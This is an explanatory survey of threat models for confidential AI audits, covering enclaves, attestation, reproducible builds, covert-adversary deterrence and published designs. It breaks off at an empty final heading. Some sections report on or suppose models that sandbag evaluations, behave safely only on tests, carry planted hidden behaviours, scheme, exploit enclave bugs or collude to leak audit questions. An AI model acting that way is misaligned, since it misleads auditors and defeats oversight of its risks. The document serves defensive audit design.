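# Threat models for joint AI training and evaluation between mutually wary developers and auditors

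## What developers and auditors each need and each hide

In an external AI audit, an organisation that did not build an AI model tests it or checks its developer's claims about it. Developers increasingly rely on these audits when deciding whether a new model is safe to release. The audits are hard to carry out because each organisation usually owns something it does not want the other to see, and the test needs both on the same computer at the same time.

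Suppose a developer has trained a language model and keeps its weights secret. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. An auditor has written 500 secret questions to test whether the model would help someone do dangerous biology. The developer and auditor rent a machine from a cloud company, the host, and a chip maker built the machine's processors. Four organisations are therefore involved, and the developer and auditor want only a score to come out of the machine.

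A threat model for this job is a written statement of what needs protecting, from whom, what those parties could do, and what everyone takes for granted. People tend to skip the last item, and it is the one that decides how much a guarantee is worth. If the scheme only works as long as the host and the chip maker do not conspire, that belongs on paper, because the developer may think it a safe bet while an auditor from another country does not. Four properties are at stake:

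- Confidentiality: the weights stay secret from the auditor, the questions stay secret from the developer, and the host learns neither.
- Integrity: the machine runs the test both sides agreed on, and nobody alters the score.
- Availability: the test finishes, and nobody can stall it or shut it down.
- Authenticity of inputs: the model in the machine is the one the developer sells, and the questions are the ones the auditor meant to ask.

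Authenticity is a separate requirement from integrity. A flawless run on the wrong model gives a useless score, and the tools that secure the run do little to verify its inputs.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for almost exactly this case. Its goals include keeping the weights and audit data confidential, tying each result to a particular model and audit version, and leaving no trace of one session for the next. It assumes one adversary on the network, who can intercept or forge messages, and another with physical or administrator access, who can copy the machine's memory or roll it back to an earlier state. It excludes attacks that merely block the service, so it does not guarantee availability. The design in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), written largely by staff of Google and the nonprofit OpenMined, does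 not guarantee availability either, because whichever party rents the protected machine can switch it off. A developer that rented the machine and then changed its mind could end the audit, though it could not read the questions.

### Private sets and required sets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what each side hides. Developers protect the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for the most advanced models, along with the architecture, the training methods and the procedure for sampling answers. They also protect their training data, partly because it was expensive to collect and partly because it may contain personal material or expose them to copyright claims. They withhold details of their safeguards because those details would help people get around them. They have a less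 legitimate reason to hide the exact version of the model, since a developer may do better by showing the auditor a cautious version and selling customers a more useful one.

The auditor needs access and information that the developer mostly wants to keep secret. It needs to know which version of the model it is testing, and it often needs a version without safeguards, because it learns little about what a model can do when the model refuses to answer. If the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, it doesn't have to ask the same question many times to average out the noise. Some methods require access to the model's internal workings, and some audits examine the training data itself. Knowing roughly how the developer built the model also helps the auditor explain odd results.

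The auditor has fewer secrets than the developer: its questions, methods and scoring rules. If the questions get into training data, the score no longer measures ability, a problem called benchmark contamination. Some questions, such as those about biology or hacking, may also be dangerous in themselves. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that an auditor able to keep its questions private could run as a business, with the questions as its intellectual property. A developer that knows the questions might also use them to cheat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of a developer training its model to underperform on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those.

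Auditors have reason to keep their methods secret even when their questions are already hidden. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which installed software in its cars that detected an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The company could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and controls the system throughout.

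Bucknall and colleagues name only two things the developer needs from the auditor: assurance that it stays within the agreed bounds, and assurance that it looks after whatever it learns. They don't list access to the auditor's questions as a need, but the easiest way for the developer to check that the auditor is staying within bounds is to watch what it types, which reveals those questions.

The paper puts all this into set notation. M stands for the developer ("model owner") and E for the auditor ("evaluator"). I_M and I_E are what each of them knows. Each party i has a private set P_i ⊂ I_i, which it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R_i ⊂ I_j, which is the part of the other party's knowledge that it needs for the audit. Two overlaps can then arise:

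- P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅: the developer wants to hide something the auditor requires.
- P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅: the auditor wants to hide something the developer requires.

Either one alone is a privacy problem. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps are non-empty.

In the running example, the first overlap contains the weights, if the auditor insists on having them, and the second contains the record of what the auditor asked. "Information" here includes datasets, know-how and assurances as well as facts, so an assurance may sometimes replace a secret. For a plain question-and-answer test, the auditor needs only the model's answers and good reason to believe that the right weights produced them. If some technique can supply that, R_E shrinks and the first overlap becomes empty without the developer giving up a secret. The developer's demand to watch the auditor can shrink in the same way, to proof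 that only agreed code ran. Not every requirement can be reduced like this. An auditor who wants to browse a training set for harmful material, for example, probably has to look at the material.

One objection to auditors keeping their tests secret is that outsiders cannot judge the quality of those tests. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest accrediting auditors or keeping secret only the tests that touch national security. Another objection is that the developer knows its model best and could help. After an early audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the auditor more access and information, though the auditor would still have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. This reply is only partly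 convincing, because it protects the auditor's secrets by asking the developer to reveal more of its own.

### Why one side usually carries the risk

Most audits today run through an API, an interface on the developer's servers that receives the auditor's questions and returns the model's answers. The model's weights stay with the developer, but the auditor's questions arrive in plain text, as Trask and colleagues note, so the developer ends up with every question the auditor sends. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what those customers send. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether auditors get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer honours it. Benchmark makers therefore limit which questions they send. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and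 withheld the fully private one.

If the auditor instead runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, its questions are safe, but the developer risks losing control of the weights because it cannot recall a file that someone has copied. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, uses this case as its example of accidental exposure. Although LLaMA was released for research rather than an audit, the leak shows why developers refuse to give auditors their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside auditor that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to protect a benchmark. Such access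 tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as auditors who work inside it.

The remaining option is a contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement. This lets either side sue over a breach, but it does not let the auditor check whether its questions have entered a training run, and leaks can still happen by accident. The developer also has more bargaining power. Audits are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away, and Bucknall and colleagues conclude that developers' secrets get strict protection while auditors get little. They warn that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to audits could shift the advantage to auditors. A neutral intermediary that sees everything is possible in principle, but both sides would have to trust it and the developer would have to give up some control.

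### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much each side has to lose depends on how much of the model the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the usual three-level scale of access from software testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the benefits and risks of each level.

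| Level | What the auditor can do | What it adds to the audit | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Finds obvious dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards | The model's behaviour, which a rival could use to train an imitation |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as word probabilities or selected activations (the model's intermediate values) | Steadier estimates and more kinds of attack | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
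| White-box | See and use everything: weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning (further training) | Searches for hidden behaviour and the mechanisms behind it | Potentially the whole model |

Papers differ on where the borders between these levels of access fall. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They treat access to documents, code and training data as a separate kind, "outside-the-box", which an auditor can have without access to the weights.

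The developer's exposure rises with the auditor's access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that each increase in access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the whole system, given unlimited money and computing power. Even the lowest level of access carries some risk. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass querying to distil OpenAI's models, which means training a new model on their answers.

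Being able to train the model also helps the auditor, but less automatically. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team tried to identify those. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts did not work, and probes of the models' activations did better but raised false alarms. When the second team could also train the models, training on a single correct worked example brought every underperformer up to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still judged only two of the five correctly.

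In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less support for deep access. They planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and tested how well an automated investigator could identify them with different tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best result, 58%, came from a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that used the model's internals helped somewhat on the easier targets, but one of them, which steered the target towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. These results come from one agent on a fixed budget, so they are weak evidence of what a skilled team with full access could do. Both experiments also relied mainly on versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. Still, an auditor asking for white-box access should probably be able to name the method that requires it.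 Of the uses tested in these experiments, training access to uncover hidden ability has the best support.

### The basic tools, and two kinds of joint work

Most attempts to avoid exposing either the questions or the weights rely on a few tools. An enclave is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine running on it, whose memory the host cannot read or alter. An attestation is a report, signed with a key held in the chip, that gives the hash of the software the enclave loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. A commitment is a published value, usually also a hash, that binds a party to some data without revealing it.

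In the running example, the auditor could publish a hash of its 500 questions a week before the test. The enclave recomputes the hash when the questions arrive, so the auditor cannot swap in harder ones undetected after learning which model it will test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a funding agency that scores applications with AI. The agency signs a list of hashes covering the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt, and stores it in a public log, so it cannot rewrite the rules afterwards.

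These devices serve both joint evaluation and joint training, but the two produce different outputs. Joint evaluation leaves the finished model unchanged, and the parties can agree to release one number and destroy the rest. Joint training produces new weights, which retain each party's contribution in some form. Hurel and colleagues recount that researchers have partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Tampering also lasts, because poisoned data changes the model for everyone who uses it later. An auditor that fine-tunes a copy of the model as a test falls between the two, since it trains the model but only wants a score. If the auditor instead let the developer train the model to refuse 250 of its questions, those questions could no longer serve as a secret test, and no enclave could remove them from the weights.

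## How threat models sort the parties into trusted and adversarial

How much protection the developer and the auditor need depends on how far each expects the other to go. Cryptographers have a standard way of stating that expectation. They developed it for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs, and it puts each party into one of four classes. In the running example, where a developer's secret model answers an auditor's 500 secret questions, the classes look like this:

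| Class | What the developer does | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: follows the procedure and doesn't try to learn more | Loads the model it sells and looks only at the score | Sends its questions and looks only at the score |
| Honest-but-curious: follows the procedure but studies whatever it sees | Loads the right model, then reads any questions that turn up in a log | Runs the agreed test, then guesses the model's size from the timing of its answers |
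| Covert: cheats if the chance of detection is low enough | Loads a more cautious model when it thinks nobody will compare hashes | Slips in extra questions whose answers would help a rival train an imitation |
| Malicious: may deviate in any way, whatever the consequences | Alters the enclave's software to send out the questions, and accepts the scandal | Submits test code that copies out the weights, then publishes them |

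A design that withstands a malicious party usually withstands less adversarial ones too, but it costs more to build and run, which is why people distinguish between them. Suppose a developer promises to delete the auditor's questions after a test through its API. That promise is enough if the developer is honest. An honest-but-curious developer would also delete the questions, but only after reading them.

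The classes describe what a party is willing to do, but not how skilled it is, and they have no obvious place for carelessness. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate threats to remote audits on two scales. One measures the attacker's capacity, from OC1 (hobby hackers) to OC5 (well-funded state campaigns). The other, from I1 to I5, measures how much the threat depends on intent. Accidentally posting an access key online scores OC1 and I1, a disgruntled contractor leaking secrets scores OC1 and I5, and state espionage scores OC5 and I5.

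These scores are judgements, and some look odd. An auditor who leaves login details in an unsecured folder scores OC3, apparently because the scale puts insiders at that level, although the mistake takes no skill. The case is still important because a careless auditor counts as honest, yet the developer can lose its weights. Cryptographers deal with this by treating a party as corrupt once an attacker controls its machines or keys, whatever the party intends. A developer deciding whether to trust an auditor therefore has to consider the security of the auditor's devices as well as its motives.

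### Covert parties and the price of cheating

Most companies in this field are probably closest to the covert class. A developer that could lose customers wants to avoid a scandal, but it may take a shortcut if it expects not to be caught. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the class in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Their definition allows a protocol to leave cheating possible as long as cheaters risk being caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

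The cryptography takes less computation if it only has to detect cheating rather than prevent it. In one common technique, one party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other leaves one copy, chosen at random, unopened and opens the rest to check that they are correct. With ten copies, a single bad copy escapes detection only if it is the unopened one, so the checker catches the cheat about nine times in ten.

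The definition leaves open how large ε should be, because that depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss on detection, and p the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings in

(1 − p)G − pL

which is negative once p is greater than G/(G + L). Suppose undetected cheating is worth $10 million to a developer and detection would cost it $200 million. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 10/210, or about 4.8%. An auditor that reruns one test in twenty, chosen at random, would just about deter this developer, as long as a rerun always exposes the cheat. If a rerun exposes only half of all cheats, the auditor has to repeat nearly one test in ten.

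This formula assumes that a detected cheater loses what it gained. That is often false when the prize is a secret, because a developer that has read the 500 questions cannot unread them. Aumann and Lindell allow for both possibilities. In their strongest definition a detected cheater learns nothing, while a weaker one lets it keep what it learned. If it keeps the gain, the average return is G − pL and the threshold rises to G/L. In the example this is 5%, which hardly matters. It matters a great deal when the gain is large compared with the loss, as some invented figures show:

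| Case | Gain, $ million | Loss, $ million | Detection chance needed if the cheater forfeits the gain | If it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer above | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 5% |
| Only one detected cheat in four leads to the penalty | 10 | 50 on average | 16.7% | 20% |
| A small auditor with only $5 million to lose | 10 | 5 | 66.7% | Cheating always pays |
| A single decisive gain | 1,000 | 200 | 83.3% | Cheating always pays |

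Unclear penalties are probably the most common problem. If neither the contract nor the law sets a penalty for showing the wrong model, the developer will guess L. It will also guess p if the checks are secret, so a secret programme of checks deters nobody. The auditor should announce how often it checks and hide only which runs it will pick.

States are harder to deter because an intelligence agency that steals weights pays no fine and loses no customers, and its government may consider the theft a success. Within a company, the person who cheats may bear very little of the resulting loss, as with the contractor in Tlaie and Farrell's example, where the loss is $200 million. A developer can therefore be covert as an organisation while employing someone malicious.

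Deterrence is therefore suited to preventing modest cheating, such as swapping model versions or slipping in extra questions, by parties that expect to do business again. It is a poor way to protect the weights of a leading model, because a single theft can bring a decisive gain.

### Trusting a party for one thing and not another

A threat model can treat the same party as trusted for one property and adversarial for another. In the running example, both sides rely on the host to keep the machine switched on, and cryptography cannot force it to. But if the enclave works, neither side has to trust the host to keep secrets.

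*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, applies this approach to running a model for customers. It has three parties: the owner of the model, the owner of the data that goes into it, and the host. In an audit, the auditor would be the data owner. The paper assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the machine that loads it, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party treats the other two as attackers when protecting its secrets. The paper covers only the running of a finished model, not training, fine-tuning or research on a model's internals, so it does not cover most white-box audits.

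The host counts as an attacker here, but the other parties still rely on it to guarantee that the hardware isolates the enclave, that the chip correctly computes the software hash used in the attestation, and that the signing key has not leaked. The host can also promise to restrict what its own staff can access, though outsiders find this difficult to check. Amazon had an outside firm review that promise for its Nitro system.

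A developer may not trust even its own staff, since an employee could be bribed or hacked. For models with dangerous abilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer could keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that its staff never have direct access to them.

The paper also separates systemic risks, which come with the components, from risks that the system's builders introduce. Systemic risks include chip flaws, breakthroughs in code-breaking, and suppliers whose products an attacker has tampered with. Builders introduce risks when they run the enclave in a debugging mode that lets others watch it, or forget to revoke an old enclave's access to the decryption key. If the old enclave has a known vulnerability, an attacker can restart it and use it to decrypt the weights. The developer and auditor can prevent such mistakes by reviewing the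 system, but for systemic risks they can mostly just install patches quickly or choose another supplier.

### Collusion, and companies with two roles

A guarantee is easier to judge when it comes with a list of the coalitions that could break it. Trask and colleagues name one such coalition for the enclaves in their double-blind evaluation. The host and the chip maker could read the questions by working together, but neither could do so alone. An auditor considering the system has to decide whether those two companies would collude, which seems unlikely for an ordinary benchmark.

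If the developer owns the cloud company, the party that most wants to see the auditor's questions needs only the chip maker's help to do so. If the developer also made the chips, it would need no partner, and the technical guarantee would give the auditor about as much assurance as the developer's word.

In the pilot that Trask and colleagues ran with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Google was both the developer and the host. Intel and Nvidia supplied the protected hardware, but Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. A malicious Google could in principle have vouched for software that nobody had agreed to. The auditor, the nonprofit AVERI, also knowingly accepted that some of the model's code would stay closed to inspection. The pilot still gives good protection against evaluation questions accidentally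 entering the training data, but it is weaker than the general design against a developer determined to get them.

*Attestable Audits* has a milder version of the problem. Its design requires users to trust the maker of the secure hardware but not the host, yet Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, for which Amazon is both. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also makes the model weights and audit questions easier to steal. Suppose three makers' enclaves each have an independent 2% chance of being broken. The chance that all three are broken, leaving no sound attestation, is 8 in a million. The chance that at least one is broken, which is enough to leak the weights and questions, is 5.9%.

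One party can also hold smaller roles that are usually separate. An enclave needs a key to decrypt the weights, and a separate key service usually holds that key and releases it after checking the enclave's attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the host runs the key service, it is technically able to decrypt the weights itself, so the developer must again trust it not to. An attacker who takes over the developer's own cloud account could also edit the rules for releasing the key and then release it.

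Whoever builds the enclave's software could add a hidden function that sends out another party's secret. The remedy is a build process that gives exactly the same result every time, so that all the parties can build the program from its source code and compare hashes. In an audit, the auditor must be able to do this too. One arrangement in the paper shares the code only between the model owner and the host, so the auditor would have to trust them.

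### How published designs compare

In another design, called auditor-in-a-box, a language model with public weights runs inside an enclave and answers agreed questions about private data. The threat model treats the parties as covert, meaning that each might try to learn more than it should or make the system behave incorrectly, but neither wants to be caught.

Treaty verification between states needs much harsher assumptions. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) asks whether enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), could show that data centres run only permitted work. The audited side has the chips in its buildings and can attack them physically, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory. The chip maker might also help its own government, and anyone with the maker's keys could sign a valid attestation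 for software that no chip had run.

| Design | Whom users must trust, and for what | Whom it guards against | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inference (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) | The hardware maker, for isolation; the host, for sound attestation | The host, the developer and the data owner, as threats to one another's secrets | Training, fine-tuning and research on internals; the links between several AI chips |
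| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | The hardware maker, for isolation and attestation | Attackers on the network or with physical or administrator access; harmful code in the model or the test | Attacks that block the service; users who extract the model through its answers |
| Double-blind evaluation (Trask and colleagues) | The chip maker, for firmware and keys; in the pilot also Google, for the attestation | The host; the developer and auditor, as threats to each other's secrets | Collusion between host and chip maker; a party that switches off the enclave it rented |
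| Auditor-in-a-box | The chip maker, for isolation and attestation; the model in the enclave, for sound answers on familiar material | The two parties, as covert cheats | Data that a party falsified beforehand; anything that never enters the enclave |
| Treaty verification (Gloria Z) | Still the chip makers, for keys and hardware, though preferably not those of one country | The state or company that holds the chips, perhaps with the chip maker's help | Work on machines outside the monitored enclaves |

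Users have to trust a chip maker in every row. This may be reasonable for a developer and auditor in the same country, since the chip maker has a large business to protect and little interest in 500 biology questions. It is riskier for two rival states, because the leading chip makers are subject to the laws of one of them.

A treaty inspector has to check that the host is running nothing besides the attested virtual machine, unlike the auditor in the running example, who only wants one score. This is hard because the host can start a second virtual machine next to it and use that one for anything, and neither machine can observe the other. By Gloria Z's rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit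 that hosted Gloria Z's fellowship.

### RUSI's list of what can go wrong

Most of these threat models start with the parties. Hurel and colleagues, in their 2026 report for RUSI, start with the damage. They list seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a model:

- Model theft: an attacker gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
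- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar.
- Model manipulation: an attacker changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an attacker gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
- Credential compromise: an attacker uses stolen login details.
- Accidental exposure: somebody leaks something by mistake.
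- Access persistence: an auditor's access stays open after the job ends, and somebody exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, meaning the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these. They also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to change the model's internals is rated the riskiest, with high ratings for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and access persistence. Asking questions and seeing evaluation results are rated the least risky overall, but no kind of access is free of risk.

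The report describes its ratings as indicative and bases them on research, public incidents and consultation with experts, including three workshops. Many of its examples come from outside auditing. Its example of stolen credentials is a 2025 case in which attackers took access tokens from a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The list is most useful as a reminder that some risks don't involve an adversary. A developer could check its own threat model against the list and find that it covers spies but not accounts that someone forgot to close.

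The report's list of risks is much less useful to the auditor than to the developer. Nearly all the risks concern the developer's property. None covers a developer that shows the auditor a false model or trains on the auditor's questions, so an auditor would have to add such risks itself. The report names auditors as threat actors only under access persistence, where it lists compromised auditors alongside states and criminals.

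### The model as a possible adversary

Hurel and colleagues mention the model itself as a third source of trouble, besides attacks and accidents. A model might scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. They set this aside to concentrate on people, and the other designs mostly do the same. *Attestable Audits* runs the model's code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which malicious code cannot tamper with the rest of the enclave. This guards against rigged code but doesn't reveal how the model will behave, because that behaviour comes from the trained weights and nobody can read it off the code.

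Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave. If the model itself is treated as an adversary, the attacker starts inside, alongside the auditor's decrypted questions, and the protections against the host do not stop it. The danger depends on what the model can do. A model that returns short answers to fixed questions can do little harm, while one that can run code could look for bugs in the enclave's software.

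Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could catch such a model. If the model tried to alter its weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But as Gloria Z notes about enclaves in general, attestation records what the machine loaded at launch, and a compromised system can change its files afterwards. The idea would only work if something trustworthy kept checking while the test ran.

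A hostile model can also spoil the audit by answering badly on purpose. The score is then misleading even if the weights and questions are the right ones and nobody has tampered with the machine. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues showed how hard this is to detect, so an auditor who suspects the model will want deeper access to it.

Deterrence does not obviously work on models. The developer would bear the $200 million loss, and there may be no loss that would deter the model. The cautious choice is to classify the model as malicious and hold the developer responsible for the model's actions.

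The model could also collude. A developer who can read the model's answers might train it to hide the auditor's questions in them. Releasing only the final score prevents most of this leakage, whether the developer planned it or the model started it on its own. If another model does the grading, it might favour a model from the same developer. With a panel of five graders from different makers deciding by majority, three would have to be corrupt to control the result. The developer and auditor at least agree that the model should not escape from the test.

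### Whether "partly adversarial" is too vague

People often describe developers and auditors as "partly adversarial", because they cooperate on a test while guarding against each other. An engineer might find this description too vague to design for. It doesn't specify whether a contract is enough, as the developer might assume, or whether every run needs a cryptographic proof, as the auditor might.

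The best answer to the charge of vagueness is to give each party a class for each property, so that anyone can check the design against the resulting list. In the running example, the auditor might classify the developer as honest-but-curious about the questions, covert about which model it loads, and honest about letting the test finish. Each entry calls for a particular safeguard. Encryption hides the questions from the developer, comparing hashes and rerunning tests often enough guards against the developer loading the wrong model, and an ordinary contract covers its commitment to let the test finish.

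Classifying a party separately for each property is hard because the properties depend on one another. Suppose the developer also builds the enclave's software. If it is willing to cheat on the software, it can add a line that sends out the questions, so it can't be classed as merely curious about them. The entry for each property therefore has to be the worst class on any route by which the party could break that property. Tracing these routes turns many of the milder entries into covert or malicious ones, which makes the design more expensive. Sometimes it is cheaper to remove a route, for instance by having the auditor build the software as well and compare the result.

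The entries are also predictions about how organisations will behave, and they can become wrong while the document stays the same. A developer short of money may start taking risks it used to avoid. If a developer buys the cloud company acting as host, the auditor has to rewrite every entry for that company.

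## How an evaluation runs inside an attested environment

Most published designs for joint evaluation use an enclave. In the running example, the developer won't send its weights, and the auditor won't send its 500 questions, until each knows what software will receive them. The run therefore starts with an enclave that holds no secrets, and most of the steps happen before any arrive.

### One run in order

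The steps below mostly follow the double-blind evaluation that Trask and colleagues described in August 2026. Other designs differ in the details.

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave with software that both parties have agreed on. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
2. The machine measures the software as it loads. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, the operating system hashes the next layer, and so on up to the program that will run the test.
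3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it, because the private key never leaves its memory.
4. The developer and the auditor each send the enclave a nonce, a random number that they use only once.
5. For each of them, the chip signs a report containing the measurement, the enclave's public key and that party's nonce.
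6. Each party checks its report. The signature must trace back to a certificate from the chip maker, the nonce must be the right one, and the measurement must match a build of the software that the party has checked.
7. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with its questions. Either may also submit code, which the other has to approve.
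8. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whichever parties the agreement names.
9. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its keys. If it wrote anything to disk, nobody can decrypt it.

The scheme is unsafe without the nonce and the fresh public key. Suppose an attacker broke into an old enclave last month and copied its private key. Without a nonce, the host could show the auditor that enclave's genuine report and then read everything the auditor sent. The public key prevents another attack, in which the host forwards a genuine report from an enclave elsewhere but collects the auditor's questions on an ordinary computer. The signed report contains the key, so the auditor encrypts its questions for the enclave that the chip measured, and the ordinary computer can't read them.

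Public-key encryption is too slow for a file as large as a model's weights, so Schnabl and colleagues combine it with a faster method. The developer uses the enclave's public key pk to generate an ordinary secret key k, along with a sealed copy of it, c. It then encrypts the model M with k:

(k, c) ← Encapsulate(pk)

c_M ← Encrypt(k, M)

The developer sends c and c_M. The enclave decrypts c with its private key to recover k, then uses k to decrypt the model from c_M. The host handles both files but can't decrypt either.

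A correct measurement doesn't help if the measured software is unsafe. If the operating system accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip has signed the report. Trask and colleagues therefore call for a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard, mouse or screen, and for applications that can send out little or no data.

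### Why builds have to be reproducible

A measurement is a long number, and the auditor can't work backwards from it to the program. If the developer tells the auditor which number to expect, a match shows only that the enclave is running the program the developer intended. The auditor can connect the number to source code it has read only by building the program from that code and hashing the result.

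The hash of the auditor's build often doesn't match the one in the chip's report, even when everyone is honest. Build tools tend to insert the date, folder names and other such details into the finished program, so two people who build the same source code get files that differ by a few bytes and have completely different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences so that the hashes can match.

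A small auditor probably can't review an entire operating system, but Trask and colleagues point out that it can delegate the rebuilding to anyone it trusts, since every honest rebuilder gets the same number. If someone has substituted different software, a single rebuilder can expose it by publishing the mismatch. Someone still has to read the source code, because a match shows which program is running but not whether it is safe.

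Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security module. Trask and colleagues argue that this requires little extra trust, because the parties already trust the chip maker for the report's signature. The chip ties the firmware version to the key that signs the report, so the auditor can reject a chip running an old version with known flaws. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a host can't use it to target one auditor. These measures help protect an auditor against the host, but not against the chip maker.

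### Tying a deployed model to its audit score

These steps establish which model took the test, but not that customers later get the same one. Schnabl and colleagues designed *Attestable Audits* to cover both. Four of its six goals are already familiar: identifying the model, identifying the version of the audit, keeping the weights and audit data secret, and leaving no trace between sessions. The other two let outsiders check the result:

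- Transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the software, model and audit, and check how the software was built.
- Output verifiability: a user can check that a reply came from the audited model.

The design has three protocols, and each repeats the sequence of starting an enclave, attesting to it, loading secrets and shutting down.

The first protocol, which is optional, prepares the model. Enclaves are often short of memory, so the developer may need to quantise the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. The developer loads the full model M into an enclave, which produces the quantised model M_q, hashes both models, and publishes an attestation that M_q came from M. Schnabl and colleagues say a developer can then deploy the full model and present the audit of the quantised one as a valid approximation. That claim seems too strong, because the attestation shows that M_q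 came from M but not that the two models behave alike.

The second protocol runs the audit. The developer loads M_q, and the auditor loads its code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces one aggregate result, R. The chip signs an attestation linking the hashes of the model and the audit to R, and the enclave publishes the attestation in a transparency log, a public record that people can check later.

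The pseudocode for this protocol mistakenly has the chip sign only the hashes of the model and the audit, although the text describes the attestation as covering the score too. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could publish a false score next to a genuine attestation. Adding the score, R, to the signed data would fix this. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols omit some details a real system would need, such as protection against replayed messages.

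The third protocol serves the model to users, and it makes the link between the audit and the deployed model:

1. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own start-up report. The user can therefore see which audit applies before typing anything.
2. The developer loads its model, and the enclave hashes it. If the hash differs from the one in the attestations, the enclave shuts down.
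3. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the enclave runs the model on it.
4. The enclave returns the reply with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

If the developer loads a different model from the one it submitted for audit, the hashes won't match and the service won't run. The check also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. A user who gets a harmful reply can show the signed record to a regulator as evidence of a gap in the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same method in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

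In return, the developer has to accept two requirements. It must serve customers from enclaves for as long as it wants to make the claim, not just during the test. Any change to the weights also changes the hash, so even a small update needs another audit, or at least an attested link to the audited version. A company that updates its model every few weeks may find the second requirement more burdensome.

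### What the prototype cost

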